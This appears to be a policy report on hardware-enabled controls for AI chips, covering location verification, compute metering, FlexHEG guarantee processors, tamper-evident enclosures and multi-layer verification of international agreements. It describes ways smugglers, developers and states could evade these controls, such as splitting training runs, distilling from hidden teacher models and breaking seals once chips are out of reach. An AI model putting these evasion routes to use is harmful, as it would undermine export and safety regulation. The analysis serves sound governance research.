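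Avellar and Grunewald think owners would barely notice these requests, because data centres already replace failed chips. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which operators replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a site with 2,000 chips would replace nine a year, so 30 requests would be more than three times the usual number. Two requests a year would be a minor burden, but would catch the same thief only 19% of the time. But if an entire shipment has disappeared, one request is enough to reveal it, so random returns suit the large diversions that matter most.

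All these checks start from a list of declared chips and places. Avellar and Grunewald point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose early reliance on inspecting facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme before the early 1990s. The agency later used much broader information about each country. Export officials would likewise need customs records and tips to find undeclared chips.

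### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location software and demonstrated it privately. Customers could choose whether to install it. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025), the software would estimate a chip's location by timing communications with Nvidia's servers, and an Nvidia official compared its accuracy to that of other internet-based services. TechInformed reports that Nvidia planned to enable the feature first on its Blackwell chips, which have stronger attestation than earlier models, and was looking at options for older ones.

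The product, now called Fleet Intelligence, is mainly meant to help customers run their data centres. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, describes a program that the customer installs on each system. It measures power use, temperature, memory traffic and how busy each chip is, and checks that servers have matching software. It sends the results to a dashboard on Nvidia's cloud platform, which also shows the customer where the chips are. Jacobs writes that the software can "pinpoint" each processor, which is a stronger claim than the one Nvidia's official made about the timing method.

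Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence generally available in May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The program is open source and only reads data from the chips. It supports the Hopper (which includes the H100), Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but uses cryptographic attestation only on the last two. Nvidia could presumably extend attestation to the H100, which can already produce attestations for other software. Fleet Intelligence does not support the older A100, although C4ADS found A100s moving along smuggling routes.

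Without attestation, a location reading is much weaker evidence, because the owner controls the server that reports it.

Some critics object to any location feature on security grounds. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* compares a bill that would require such features with the Clipper chip of the 1990s, where a researcher found a major flaw. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that Clipper let officials read private communications and that the bill forbids back doors of that kind.

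The comparison with Clipper is weak, because a chip can sign a random number without revealing any customer's data. But the broader concern is reasonable, because firmware that answers outside messages gives attackers another place to look for flaws, and a central record of where thousands of valuable chips are would interest thieves and foreign intelligence services. Limiting what the chip discloses would help with the risk from a central record. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that the chip could measure the landmark server's response time itself, then report only that it is in a permitted area.

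Fleet Intelligence also cannot switch chips off or change how they work. These limits matter to foreign customers. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and remote shutdown functions in its H20 chips. Nvidia denies having built such functions.

### From an option to a condition of business

Jacobs thought the software was unlikely to do much against smuggling, because operators could decline to use it. In November 2026 Nvidia began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol in Fleet Intelligence if they want to become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to scarce chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which cites Bloomberg. Nvidia had not said whether existing partners must enrol too.

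On 30 November, with its chief executive, Jensen Huang, about to testify in Congress, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool would let them show which chips they have, and where, when the Commerce Department audits them. Nvidia also promised to keep checking customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

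Nvidia's announcement did not give a start date, specify which chip generations the rule covers or explain what happens to companies that refuse, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* also found no enforcement procedure or penalties. TecnoAndroid adds that Nvidia has not explained exactly how it will verify location during an audit.

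It is also unclear how much Nvidia can see between audits. Jacobs suggests Nvidia can notice chips in forbidden regions, but Tom's Hardware reports that the company does not automatically receive location data from every customer. If customers can decide when to share their data, a diversion could go unnoticed until the next audit.

Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the world had computing power equal to about 22 million H100s at the end of 2025. Even if each covered processor has the computing power of two or three H100s, the tool covers only about 1% of that total. Most customers using the tool probably enrolled while it was voluntary, so they are likely to be among the least inclined to smuggle chips.

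A contract constrains only companies that sign it and intend to honor it. Many buyers get Nvidia's chips from server makers, distributors or small resellers, and may have no agreement with Nvidia. Erich Grunewald told Transformer that smuggling usually involves a shell company or distributor in a third country. A shell company that plans to disappear has no reason to protect a partnership with Nvidia.

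The requirement could still catch an established cloud company that moves some of its chips and wants to buy more. It might also push smugglers from such companies to buyers that no tool covers. To detect smuggling through those buyers, Nvidia would need every chip to report from the moment it is switched on, whoever owns it, and somebody would have to follow up on any that never report.

### The right place and the wrong user

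A location check cannot detect a barred company that rents chips over the internet, because the chips stay where they should be.

Nvidia says it is applying the Commerce Department's November 2026 remote access rules worldwide. The rules require cloud companies to know who their customers are. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that auditors could examine how much computing capacity a cloud company provides to each customer, and rate this moderately effective. Fleet Intelligence already measures how busy each chip is, but does not show who is renting it.

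## Measuring and limiting what chips compute, 2024 to 2026

A customer whose identity the cloud company has checked can still use chips in their declared data centre to train a model in breach of the rules. Rules about training mostly depend on how much computation it takes. Under the EU AI Act, a developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP must generally assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

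Compute metering would let a regulator check such figures. The chip counts its operations, or a closely related quantity such as clock cycles, and signs the total with its private key. Connecting the counts from thousands of chips to one model is harder.

### From one chip to a training run

Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 H100s, and each averages 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second, the rate assumed earlier for a monthly licence. Together they perform 4 × 10^18 FLOP a second, so they reach the EU threshold in

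10^25 / (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days.

A regulator could not tell from the chips' readings, or from a count of monthly licences, whether the chips had trained one model or run unrelated jobs. It also needs to know which chips worked together.

The developer's account of this may be false. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives the example of a developer who claims to use 80% of a data centre for running finished models and 20% for training, when the whole facility is training one model. With the 10,000 chips above, that developer would report 2 × 10^24 FLOP of training instead of 10^25. The developer could also describe successive stages of one training run as separate projects.

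Adding up the chips' own counts can also count the same operations more than once. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B. B performs 1,000 more and returns its result with a running total of 3,000. If A adds that to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips have performed only 3,000 operations. Chips in a training run exchange results constantly, so this double counting would soon make the total meaningless.

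Petrie and Aarne's solution is for each chip to keep a separate count for every chip that has contributed to its data. It attaches the whole list to whatever it sends. The receiving chip compares the two lists and, for each contributing chip *i*, keeps the higher number:

new count for *i* = max(own count for *i*, received count for *i*).

The total is the sum of the list. In the example, A's list shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, and the list stays correct no matter how often the chips pass the data back and forth.

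Each entry takes about 28 bytes, so a list covering a million chips would be roughly 30 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne consider this small compared with the gigabytes that AI chips typically exchange. The size would matter more for a chip that sends many short messages, since each message would need the list, but they suggest that some chips could summarise the counts for a group.

The list starts from zero when someone switches the chips on, so a developer could exploit this by training a model at one site, saving it, and loading it at another as if it were ordinary data. To prevent this, an auditor could inspect incoming data and publish its hash, or the chips could refuse outside data until a waiting period had passed. Petrie and Aarne imagine a limit of 10^26 FLOP per run and a three-month wait. Reaching 10^27 FLOP would then require ten successive runs, which they say would take at least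 30 months. But ten runs have only nine waits between them, so the minimum is 27 months plus training time.

Developers can also split a training run among several cloud companies. Ansari reports a RAND analysis of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train. In theory, its developers could have presented the work as 58 separate runs of 10^22 FLOP. Unless the cloud companies share information, none of them would see the total.

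### Three designs for a meter

The three main designs differ in how much of this problem they can solve.

| Design | What it sees | Main cost | Stage of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing performance counters | One chip's operations, memory use, power and traffic | Low, because the circuits exist | On sale in the H100, but not secured for this purpose |
| Checks embedded across the chip | How much of its allowance the chip has used | Under 1% of the chip, by Petrie's estimate | Design on paper |
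| Separate guarantee processor (FlexHEG) | Data and instructions entering and leaving the chip | A second processor, encryption and a sealed enclosure | Design on paper, with a prototype that measures power |

The existing counters are the quickest option. RAND suggested adding logic that would stop a chip when it reaches the maximum set by its licence. Ansari thinks the counters could be useful for domestic regulation in the near term, where cloud companies cooperate. That seems reasonable, because a domestic regulator can visit a data centre and fine a company that falsifies its readings. The counters show how much data a chip sends, but not which model the data belongs to.

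The embedded design, the off-switch with thousands of security blocks, could cap a chip's total use but could not link that use to a particular model. Ansari also doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for each block, because smartcard makers need extra circuitry to stop attackers from working out secrets from power use or disrupting a check with a voltage spike. But even if each of 10,000 blocks were doubled in size, together they would use only 1% of an H100's transistors. The extra power and design effort are probably bigger obstacles than the space.

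FlexHEG's guarantee processor is the only one of these designs that could keep the list of contributions. Petrie and Aarne would place it, or a buffer it can read, on the only path into and out of the chip, an arrangement they call an interlock. It can then detect which chips exchange data without relying on the AI chip's own reports. To check a calculation, the processor would repeat a random part and compare the answers. Petrie and Aarne suggest making it about 1/192 as powerful as an Nvidia Blackwell chip, enough to check the work of one of that chip's 192 main computing units.

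The interlock would also encrypt the traffic between chips, so that nobody could read or alter it. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting an H100's fast links to other chips would take computing power equal to about 3% of the chip's own. Encrypting all traffic to its memory as well would take a further 11%. Dedicated encryption circuits might reduce this overhead. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1% to 2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with strong support from senior officials. Ansari notes that nobody has published how much performance a chip would lose if all its traffic passed through a guarantee processor.

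The enclosure is another engineering problem because it has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat from each chip while keeping probes out. Sensors in its walls would detect a breach, then erase the chip's keys or destroy the chip, for example by discharging capacitors into it. Petrie and Aarne found four security devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US standard for protecting cryptographic hardware, but none was an AI chip. They think a state could probably defeat even the best current enclosures.

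Petrie and Aarne accept a weaker, tamper-evident enclosure if the aim is only to verify what chips have done. For chips that must obey rules in future, they keep the standard of the *flex HEGs memo*, that any bypass must disable the chip.

Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, which now looks unlikely. They estimated that new chips with FlexHEG built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in leading AI development, counting from when a manufacturer starts work. A $10 million to $100 million project might instead adapt the network interface controller, which connects a chip to the wider network. If that component proved easy to integrate, deployment could take two to four years. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that nobody had fabricated FlexHEG or the embedded design, or tested either against physical attack.

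### Proving facts about training without revealing it

A regulator may also want to know which data a developer used, or whether the developer ran a required safety test. An attested workload record could provide evidence. Keys built into the server's processors sign a record of the software that starts, along with a temporary key for that session. The temporary key then signs the code and data that the server loads later. An auditor with the full logs can check the signatures and see whether the developer's account matches the logs. In 2025, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were working on such software.

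Full logs would expose trade secrets, so both sides could agree on a checking program and run it in the chip's trusted execution environment or on a guarantee processor. The program would read the logs and sign only its conclusion. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* gives the example of a certificate that doesn't reveal the exact number of FLOP used to train a model, only that it was below some limit. The auditor wouldn't see the data or the model's weights, but would have to trust the checking program.

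A total is fairly easy to check this way. Proving that a developer did not use a risky training method is much harder, because it requires interpreting what the chips were doing. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested them against developers who disguise their work. A false alarm would also put an honest developer in a difficult position, since the obvious way to disprove it is to reveal the workload.

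Petrie and Aarne prefer to have developers declare each operation as the chips perform it, so a guarantee processor can check a sample. They estimate this would create about 10 kilobytes of records per second for each chip, or a gigabyte per second for 100,000 chips. No single device could keep the complete record of a long training run, so the processors would have to share the work of checking it.

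The protected environments available in early 2025 were too small for leading models. According to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia's early version could cover one server but not several working together, while large training runs use thousands of chips. Nvidia did not claim that this version could withstand sophisticated physical attacks.

Even a perfect record covers only the chips that produced it, so a developer could present records of a small, permitted training run while training a forbidden model on other chips. The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates checking that declared work complies with the rules from checking that no large undeclared work exists.

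One proposal for known data centres is to repeat parts of the declared work, then compare the declared total with an estimate, based on power meter readings, of how much computation the chips could have done. If a data centre used enough electricity for 10^25 FLOP and its owner declared 2 × 10^24, inspectors would ask about the rest. But estimating computation from power use is an open research problem. The owner might also have an innocent explanation, since an inefficient program can use a lot of electricity without doing much useful work.

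Power meters in known data centres cannot detect a hidden data centre, so Baker and colleagues rely partly on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies to find one. These methods need little new technology, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues expect that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI, but that cheaters could probably get around checks on or near the chips until the research advances substantially.

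### Limiting how many chips work together

Another way to restrict large training runs is to limit the number of chips that can exchange data quickly. The January 2024 RAND paper that proposed offline licensing also proposed a "fixed set", in which the maker or a regulator would authorise a particular group of chips, called a pod, to communicate with one another at high speed. Their connections to chips outside the pod would be slow. According to Ansari, CNAS discussed a limit of 1 gigabyte a second, taken from a BIS request for comment. An H100's fast links carry 900 gigabytes a second.

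If two pods were training a model with 100 billion weights, they would need to exchange an update for each weight. At two bytes per weight, the updates would come to 200 gigabytes, which would take about 0.2 seconds to send at the H100's full speed and 200 seconds at the restricted speed. In ordinary training, chips exchange updates after every step, often many times a minute, so the restriction would make connecting the pods almost useless.

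O'Gara and colleagues describe a more flexible version, in which a regulator can raise or lower the number of chips allowed to work together. Each chip has a cryptographic identity and exchanges data only with chips that can prove theirs. Encrypted connections could enforce this limit, because a chip without the right key could not read the data. The same encryption would help protect a model's weights from theft, which gives developers a reason to want at least part of the system.

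Either limit would affect legitimate work. Leading developers use more than 100,000 H100s for a single system, and a cap would apply to them whether or not they had followed safety rules. Large scientific simulations also need fast connections between many chips. A regulator could authorise larger groups of chips for approved customers, but would then have to judge applications and respond quickly when plans changed.

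Repairs are also awkward, especially for a fixed set of chips. At the replacement rate of 0.45% a year that Avellar and Grunewald cite, a cluster of 100,000 chips would need about 450 replacements a year, or more than one a day. Each would need permission to join its pod. Easy approval might let a smuggler use the repair process to enlarge a pod, while slow approval would leave expensive equipment idle. O'Gara and colleagues list secure replacement and the right size for a pod as open questions.

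O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could carry the averaged updates between pods, so an attacker would not have to defeat every chip. A usage meter is stronger in this respect, because hiding the work of 10,000 chips would mean falsifying thousands of separate counts, unless one flaw affected them all.

### Which mechanisms are ready

One of the two main surveys of these mechanisms, by O'Gara and colleagues, draws on an August 2024 workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. It covers verifiable training, limits on linked chips, location checks and offline licensing, and mostly identifies attacks and unanswered questions. The other, written by Ansari in April 2026, rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms, including some that need no changes to chips.

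| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Cloud billing records, site inspections, export controls |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Timed location checks, chip registers, customer identity checks |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Compute metering, FlexHEG claims, hardware off-switches |
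| Speculative | An idea without a clear way to build it | Limits on linked chips built into the chip, joint government control of training runs |

Ansari then considers how well each mechanism suits domestic regulation, an agreement between two states, a treaty among many states, and self-regulation by industry. The main finding is that the mechanisms most needed for a treaty are the least mature. A domestic regulator can start with cloud companies' billing records and identity checks, but a treaty needs evidence that rival governments would accept from one another. The mechanisms Ansari lists for that purpose include metering, proof of how a model was trained, FlexHEG and off-switches, all of which still require research.

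The ratings are Ansari's own judgements, based on a review of work published between 2022 and 2026, not on tests or a survey of experts. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating. Ansari acknowledges that secret or commercial projects may be further ahead. The ratings also leave out the cost of changing the chips, and some depend heavily on the setting. For example, workload classification is rated as currently deployable among cooperative cloud companies, but that is little evidence of how it would perform against a government trying to hide a training run.

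The gap is also smaller than the main finding suggests. Ansari's core mechanisms for a treaty include site inspections, which are ready now, and controls on chipmaking equipment, which are partly in force. States could begin with these and add metering later. Until then, they would have reasonable evidence about where large data centres are, but much weaker evidence about what runs inside them.

### Cheaper, scattered and longer-running computation

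Ansari cites an estimate that the computation used to train leading systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate it grows tenfold in 20 months, so a fixed threshold soon covers many models that are no longer at the frontier. This is a reason to raise the threshold, and one group of researchers has recommended increasing the EU's to 10^26. But better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given dangerous ability, which is a reason to lower the threshold, though doing so would burden more universities and small companies.

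These trends make a meter's reading a poorer guide to risk, but they do not make the meter useless, since it can count towards whichever threshold a regulator chooses. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) still describes computing power as a promising point for verification, partly on the expectation that AI will rely on it more as systems gain wider abilities. Both trends can continue together, with the most capable models remaining visible through their use of chips while older abilities become available to people with too few chips to attract attention.

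Developers can also reuse completed work. Ansari describes a loophole in which a developer trains a large "teacher" model above the threshold, never releases it, and uses its answers to train a smaller model that stays below the threshold. A simple meter would count only the smaller model's training. Petrie and Aarne's list would also include the teacher's training if the developer used FlexHEG chips throughout and kept the records attached to the data.

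This solution could cover too many models. If a hospital lightly fine-tuned a model that had taken 10^26 FLOP to train, the new version would inherit the full count, even though such fine-tuning typically needs less than 1% of the original computation. A regulator would have to decide whether the hospital should have the same duties as the original developer.

Distributed training threatens limits on linked chips more directly, because some newer methods let groups of chips work separately for long periods before they exchange updates. In INTELLECT-1, a decentralised training run cited by Ansari, groups synchronised once every 38 minutes. In the two-pod example, a 200-second exchange every 38 minutes would add only about 9% to the training time. A delay of a few seconds on incoming data, which Petrie and Aarne suggest might hinder sites that train in parallel, would have almost no effect.

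The demonstrations that Ansari cites involve models of up to 10 billion weights and are still well below the regulatory thresholds. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each fragment of text, so a model of that size trained on a trillion fragments would need about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1% of the EU threshold. Ansari's sources consider it unclear whether such methods can keep up with the frontier. If they can, O'Gara and colleagues expect them mainly to weaken attested workload records and limits on linked chips, because nobody may know which sites belong to the same run. Licences and location checks would be affected less, since they apply to each chip wherever it operates.

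Running a finished model also takes computation, and using more of it can make the model more capable. A developer can let a model reason for longer before it answers, or have it produce many answers and choose the best. If the 10,000 chips in the first example did nothing but answer users' questions, they would perform another 10^25 FLOP every 29 days. None of this computation counts towards a threshold on training.

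As developers devote more chips to running models, training also becomes easier to pass off as ordinary use. Ansari notes that FlexHEG's designers propose to account for everything a chip did, which could show that it had no capacity left for forbidden work. That would still require a reliable way to distinguish training from ordinary use, and the two increasingly overlap. Developers now have models generate practice answers and then train them on the successful ones, so some of the computation used to run a model is part of training the next version. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that their list might miss work on failed attempts, because a chip passes on its count only when it sends its results.

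## How far the comparison with consumer devices holds

Phones and consoles show that a company can sell millions of devices that reject some of their owners' instructions. The locks on an AI chip would have to work against much richer owners, often in countries where the chip's maker has no legal power over them.

| Point of comparison | Phones, consoles and graphics cards | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
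| Who holds the keys | The maker, to protect its own business | The maker, a regulator or several governments, which may disagree |
| Who attacks the lock | Hobbyists, pirates, thieves and cheats | Smugglers, barred companies and perhaps states with laboratories and years of access |
| What one defeated device is worth | Usually a few hundred dollars | About $30,000 for an H100, though a large training run needs thousands |
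| Whether it must go online | Often, for activation, updates or multiplayer games | No, so Petrie proposes permissions that expire |
| How fast the maker can repair a flaw | Two months for the driver that removed Nvidia's mining limit; never for the iPhone's Boot ROM | Perhaps as fast for firmware, if the owner installs the update; about two years for silicon, with the next generation |
| Whether one failure spreads | Yes, once somebody publishes a method that works on every unit | Yes for a shared flaw or a stolen signing key; no if each chip needs its own laboratory work |

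AI chips look harder to protect than consumer devices on most of these points, but they are much easier to inspect. Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre processors in 2023, according to an estimate that Baker and colleagues cite, and the ones that matter most sit together in large buildings, whereas nobody could inspect the phones in people's pockets. The high price of AI chips also makes protection easier to justify, since a $300 protective part would double the price of a $300 console but add only 1% to the price of an H100.

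The price also determines how much an attacker can afford. Suppose it costs *F* to find a way past the lock and *c* to apply it to each chip, and an unlocked chip is worth *v* to the attacker. The attack pays if the number of chips *n* satisfies

*n* > *F*/(*v* − *c*).

If the research costs $10 million, each chip then needs $5,000 of work, and an unlocked chip is worth $30,000, the attacker breaks even at 400 chips, the number in a small data centre. If each chip needs $40,000 of laboratory work, the attacker loses money on every chip. Ansari makes a similar point about states, which could probably alter a single chip but would find it economically implausible to alter thousands one at a time.

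This protection disappears if an attacker can use one flaw to unlock every chip, because *c* then falls almost to zero. A government that cannot buy the chips legally may also value them at far more than their price. Designers therefore gain most by making an attacker repeat the work on every chip, as Petrie's embedded security blocks are meant to do.

Chipmakers have spent little on finding such flaws first. Baker and colleagues (2025) report that companies rarely pay outsiders more than $100,000 for finding even a critical hardware flaw, and that Nvidia had no such programme. A barred company with 10,000 H100s, worth $300 million, could easily offer more. In 2024 CNAS proposed a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of existing AI chips.

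### Three kinds of adversary

CNAS distinguishes three settings by how much attackers will spend and whether they mind being caught. O'Gara and colleagues use the same definitions. The last column of the table follows from CNAS's plan to introduce the technology in stages.

| Setting | How attackers behave | Security needed |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally adversarial | They spend little and are very anxious to avoid discovery | Sound secure boot and up-to-date firmware |
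| Covertly adversarial | They spend a lot but still want to avoid discovery | Tamper-evident hardware, with inspections |
| Openly adversarial | They spend a great deal and do not mind discovery | Hardware as close to tamper-proof as possible |

A large cloud company that depends on Nvidia for its next order of chips probably belongs in the first setting. A government that has signed a treaty and wants to cheat belongs in the second. A smuggler's customer in China belongs in the third, since it would lose little if American officials found out.

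People who unlock their own phones do not fit the scheme well, because they are open adversaries who rarely mind if Apple finds out, but each has a tiny budget. They are effective because they share what they find. Withstanding their attacks is a real test of a lock, but it differs from withstanding a state laboratory that keeps its results secret.

Smugglers can also move a chip out of inspectors' reach. While it is in a Malaysian data centre, its owner may leave a seal intact because inspectors might check it. Once it reaches Shenzhen, no American inspector will look at the seal, so the new owner can break it. Tamper-evidence can help to deter diversion or reveal preparations for it, but it cannot stop anyone from using a chip that has already been diverted. Tamper-evident chips, which CNAS suggests as the next step after firmware updates, therefore suit countries that allow inspections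 much better than they suit the main destination for smuggled chips.

### Seals, enclosures and physical identities

O'Gara and colleagues define tamper-evident measures as those that let an inspector notice an attack quickly and cheaply. They call a device tamper-proof if no relevant attacker has the ability and budget to tamper with it. The second definition depends on who the attackers are, so a chip could be tamper-proof against a smuggler but not against an intelligence agency.

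The simplest tamper-evident device is a seal that breaks when someone opens the case. It must be hard to copy, or an attacker could replace the broken seal with a duplicate. Some seals and enclosures therefore use physical variation between units, as Tee and Happel's chip fingerprints do. The maker records each unit's pattern, and an inspector later checks that it matches. The stickers in the Super Micro case, which allegedly came off with a hair dryer, had no such protection.

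*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) explains that established methods encase the chip in packaging that nobody can remove without visible damage. This is difficult for AI chips because cooling and fast connections have to pass through the package.

More elaborate enclosures detect tampering themselves. One design surrounds the electronics with a fine electrical mesh and reacts if someone cuts it. Another fills the enclosure with radio waves and detects changes in how they reflect. Either can trigger the same responses as a FlexHEG enclosure, such as erasing the chip's keys. But the sensors need power, so without a battery, someone could open the enclosure undetected during shipping.

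Physical variation offers a way around the battery. In a design that O'Gara and colleagues describe, the enclosure's own irregularities supply the key:

1. At the factory, a circuit measures the electrical properties of the finished enclosure and turns the measurements into a key *K*.
2. The chip encrypts its secrets with *K* and does not store *K* itself.
3. Each time the chip starts, the circuit measures the enclosure again and recreates *K*.
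4. If somebody has drilled through the enclosure, the measurements have changed. The circuit produces a different key, and the secrets stay encrypted.

Once the chip is running, the same circuit can detect a breach and erase *K*. It has to tolerate small changes caused by heat but still detect a small hole, which may be difficult around a processor that uses hundreds of watts. Identities based on variations inside the chip's memory are simpler, but they only help to identify the chip or create a key, and do not protect the rest of the chip from tampering.

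False alarms matter more on AI chips than on phones. Suppose each enclosure wrongly detects a breach once every ten years. A cluster of 10,000 chips would then have 1,000 false alarms a year. If each one destroyed a $30,000 chip, the losses would be $30 million a year, a tenth of what the chips cost. Erasing a key that the maker can restore would be cheaper, but the maker would then need a safe way to tell an accident from an attack.

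Tamper-evident hardware avoids this problem because it leaves the response to people, but that also means people have to look. Suppose an owner has 100,000 chips and has altered 5,000 of them. If inspectors choose 60 at random and always recognise a broken seal, their chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%.

If they recognise only half of the broken seals, it falls to about 78%.

Whether this deters cheating depends on the penalty. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on LessWrong, borrows a condition from cryptography: if *p* is the chance of detection, *C* the cost of being caught and *G* the gain from cheating, an owner who wants to stay hidden is deterred when

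*p* × *C* > *G*.

With a 95% chance of detection, the penalty only has to be slightly larger than the gain to deter cheating. If the owner alters 100 chips instead of 5,000, the same inspection has a 6% chance of finding one, and the penalty has to be about 17 times the gain. But the owner also gains much less from altering 100 chips.

Inspections and seals depend on each other. An inspection shows what a system is like on one day, and the owner could change it the next. *AI Verification*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), treats anti-tamper techniques as a way to keep a system compliant after an initial inspection.

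### What commercial protected environments promise

The trusted execution environments on sale today mainly protect cloud customers from other customers and from the cloud company's software and administrators. Ansari quotes RAND's judgement that the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Ansari also cites the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, for the point that sophisticated physical attacks are generally out of scope for these systems.

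*Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) states the assumptions that the manufacturer is honest and that people with physical access will not attack. Research published in 2025 showed that commercial trusted execution environments can fail when someone with physical access attacks them.

Such failures do not break the vendors' promises, which do not cover an exported chip whose owner wants to cheat. The protection they offer may satisfy a bank that rents a server in a guarded building. The UK AI Security Institute has used the technology to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with the AI developer Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined, and all three had reason to want it to work.

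A games console is a better model for resisting physical attack than the AI chip's own security features, because console makers have always had to assume that the attacker owns the device and can open it. The Xbox One's start-up security, designed on that assumption, lasted more than ten years. But a console can give up some speed for security more easily than an AI chip can. A hardware security expert told Baker and colleagues that it is "very difficult" to persuade chip companies to accept a loss of performance.

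### When neither side trusts the chip

Under export controls, the United States can reasonably trust Nvidia and worry only about the chip's owner. An agreement between the United States and China would be harder, because each side would also have to trust chips that the other had designed or could have influenced. American inspectors might worry that China had altered the chips in its data centres. China might suspect an American chip of containing a hidden shutdown function, as its regulator did with the H20, and the United States would have similar doubts about Chinese chips.

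Someone could add a hidden circuit at several points in a chip's supply chain. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, notes that most chip designers have no factories and depend on foundries abroad. It examines what several dishonest companies in the chain could do together. Ansari considers such tampering the most serious threat from states, because a change made during design or manufacturing would affect an entire production run.

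Ordinary testing is poor at finding such a change because it checks that a chip does what its designers intended, and a hidden circuit need not interfere with that. Inspectors can take apart a random sample of chips, which should include the circuit if every chip has it, but they still have to recognise it among the 80 billion transistors of an H100. They would also need to compare the chip with its design, which Nvidia would be reluctant to give to a rival government.

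*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys the available defences from design through manufacturing and finds that no single technique is enough. It recommends several layers of checks, with the most demanding ones for the most critical chips. Neutral verification authorities could examine the evidence, and companies could supply it through private data-sharing methods without publishing their designs. This is a research programme that would need competing companies to cooperate.

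*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a smaller task, building one data centre that both sides trust. Each side would still need to be confident that no supplier, including Nvidia, TSMC and the memory maker Micron, had introduced a weakness. Open-source processors offer some precedent, but they are far slower than leading AI chips. The paper suggests the work might take years of collaboration. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* calls the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem with using trusted execution environments for such monitoring.

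A small, separate security processor would be easier to examine than a whole AI chip. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue that their guarantee processor would have its most distinctive advantages in international agreements. It could use an open-source design, such as OpenTitan, which both governments in an agreement could study before production. They would still have to check that the factory had built that design and added nothing.

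### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues, drawing partly on 18 expert interviews, describe six ways for states to check compliance with an AI agreement. They call these layers because each could in principle be enough on its own, and several together would cover one another's failures. One uses security features inside the AI chips, two use separate devices, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers.

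The on-chip layer starts with secure boot that is at least tamper-evident. Approved firmware would make each chip sign a record of the code and data it used, and the owner could not simply leave out a forbidden job. The chip's vendor normally decides which firmware to approve, but Baker and colleagues suggest it may be possible to transfer this authority to a verifier by revoking the vendor's keys.

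They also consider chips that refuse to run work outside the rules, which would help with hidden data centres. A government might reject a foreign power's veto over its computers, so they describe a version of the operating licence without a veto. A country would issue licences to its own chips from a few known machines. The other side would monitor all communication with those machines, so it would learn of every licence but could not withhold any.

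On-chip records could leave the smallest margin of error, because the chip has direct access to its own code and data. But Baker and colleagues judge that current chips, and the generation after them, are unlikely to be secure enough. Intel counted 55 flaws discovered in 2024 in the confidential computing and root-of-trust technology that it and AMD make. Many of the experts Baker and colleagues interviewed favoured a separate part of the chip used only for security, whereas Nvidia's AI chips ran security tasks on a processor that is also used for other work. Phone security is more encouraging, since publicly known ways to unlock an iPhone now work only on phones that haven't been updated for years.

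The table gives the main unsolved problems for each technical layer.

| Layer | How it would work | What researchers still have to solve |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the chip | The chip signs records of its own work | Recognising disguised code and data; checking a finished chip against its design; producing well-tested open designs and getting chipmakers to adopt them |
| Network taps | Devices record a sample of the data that chips exchange | Building suitable taps; confirming that a cluster ran only the declared work |
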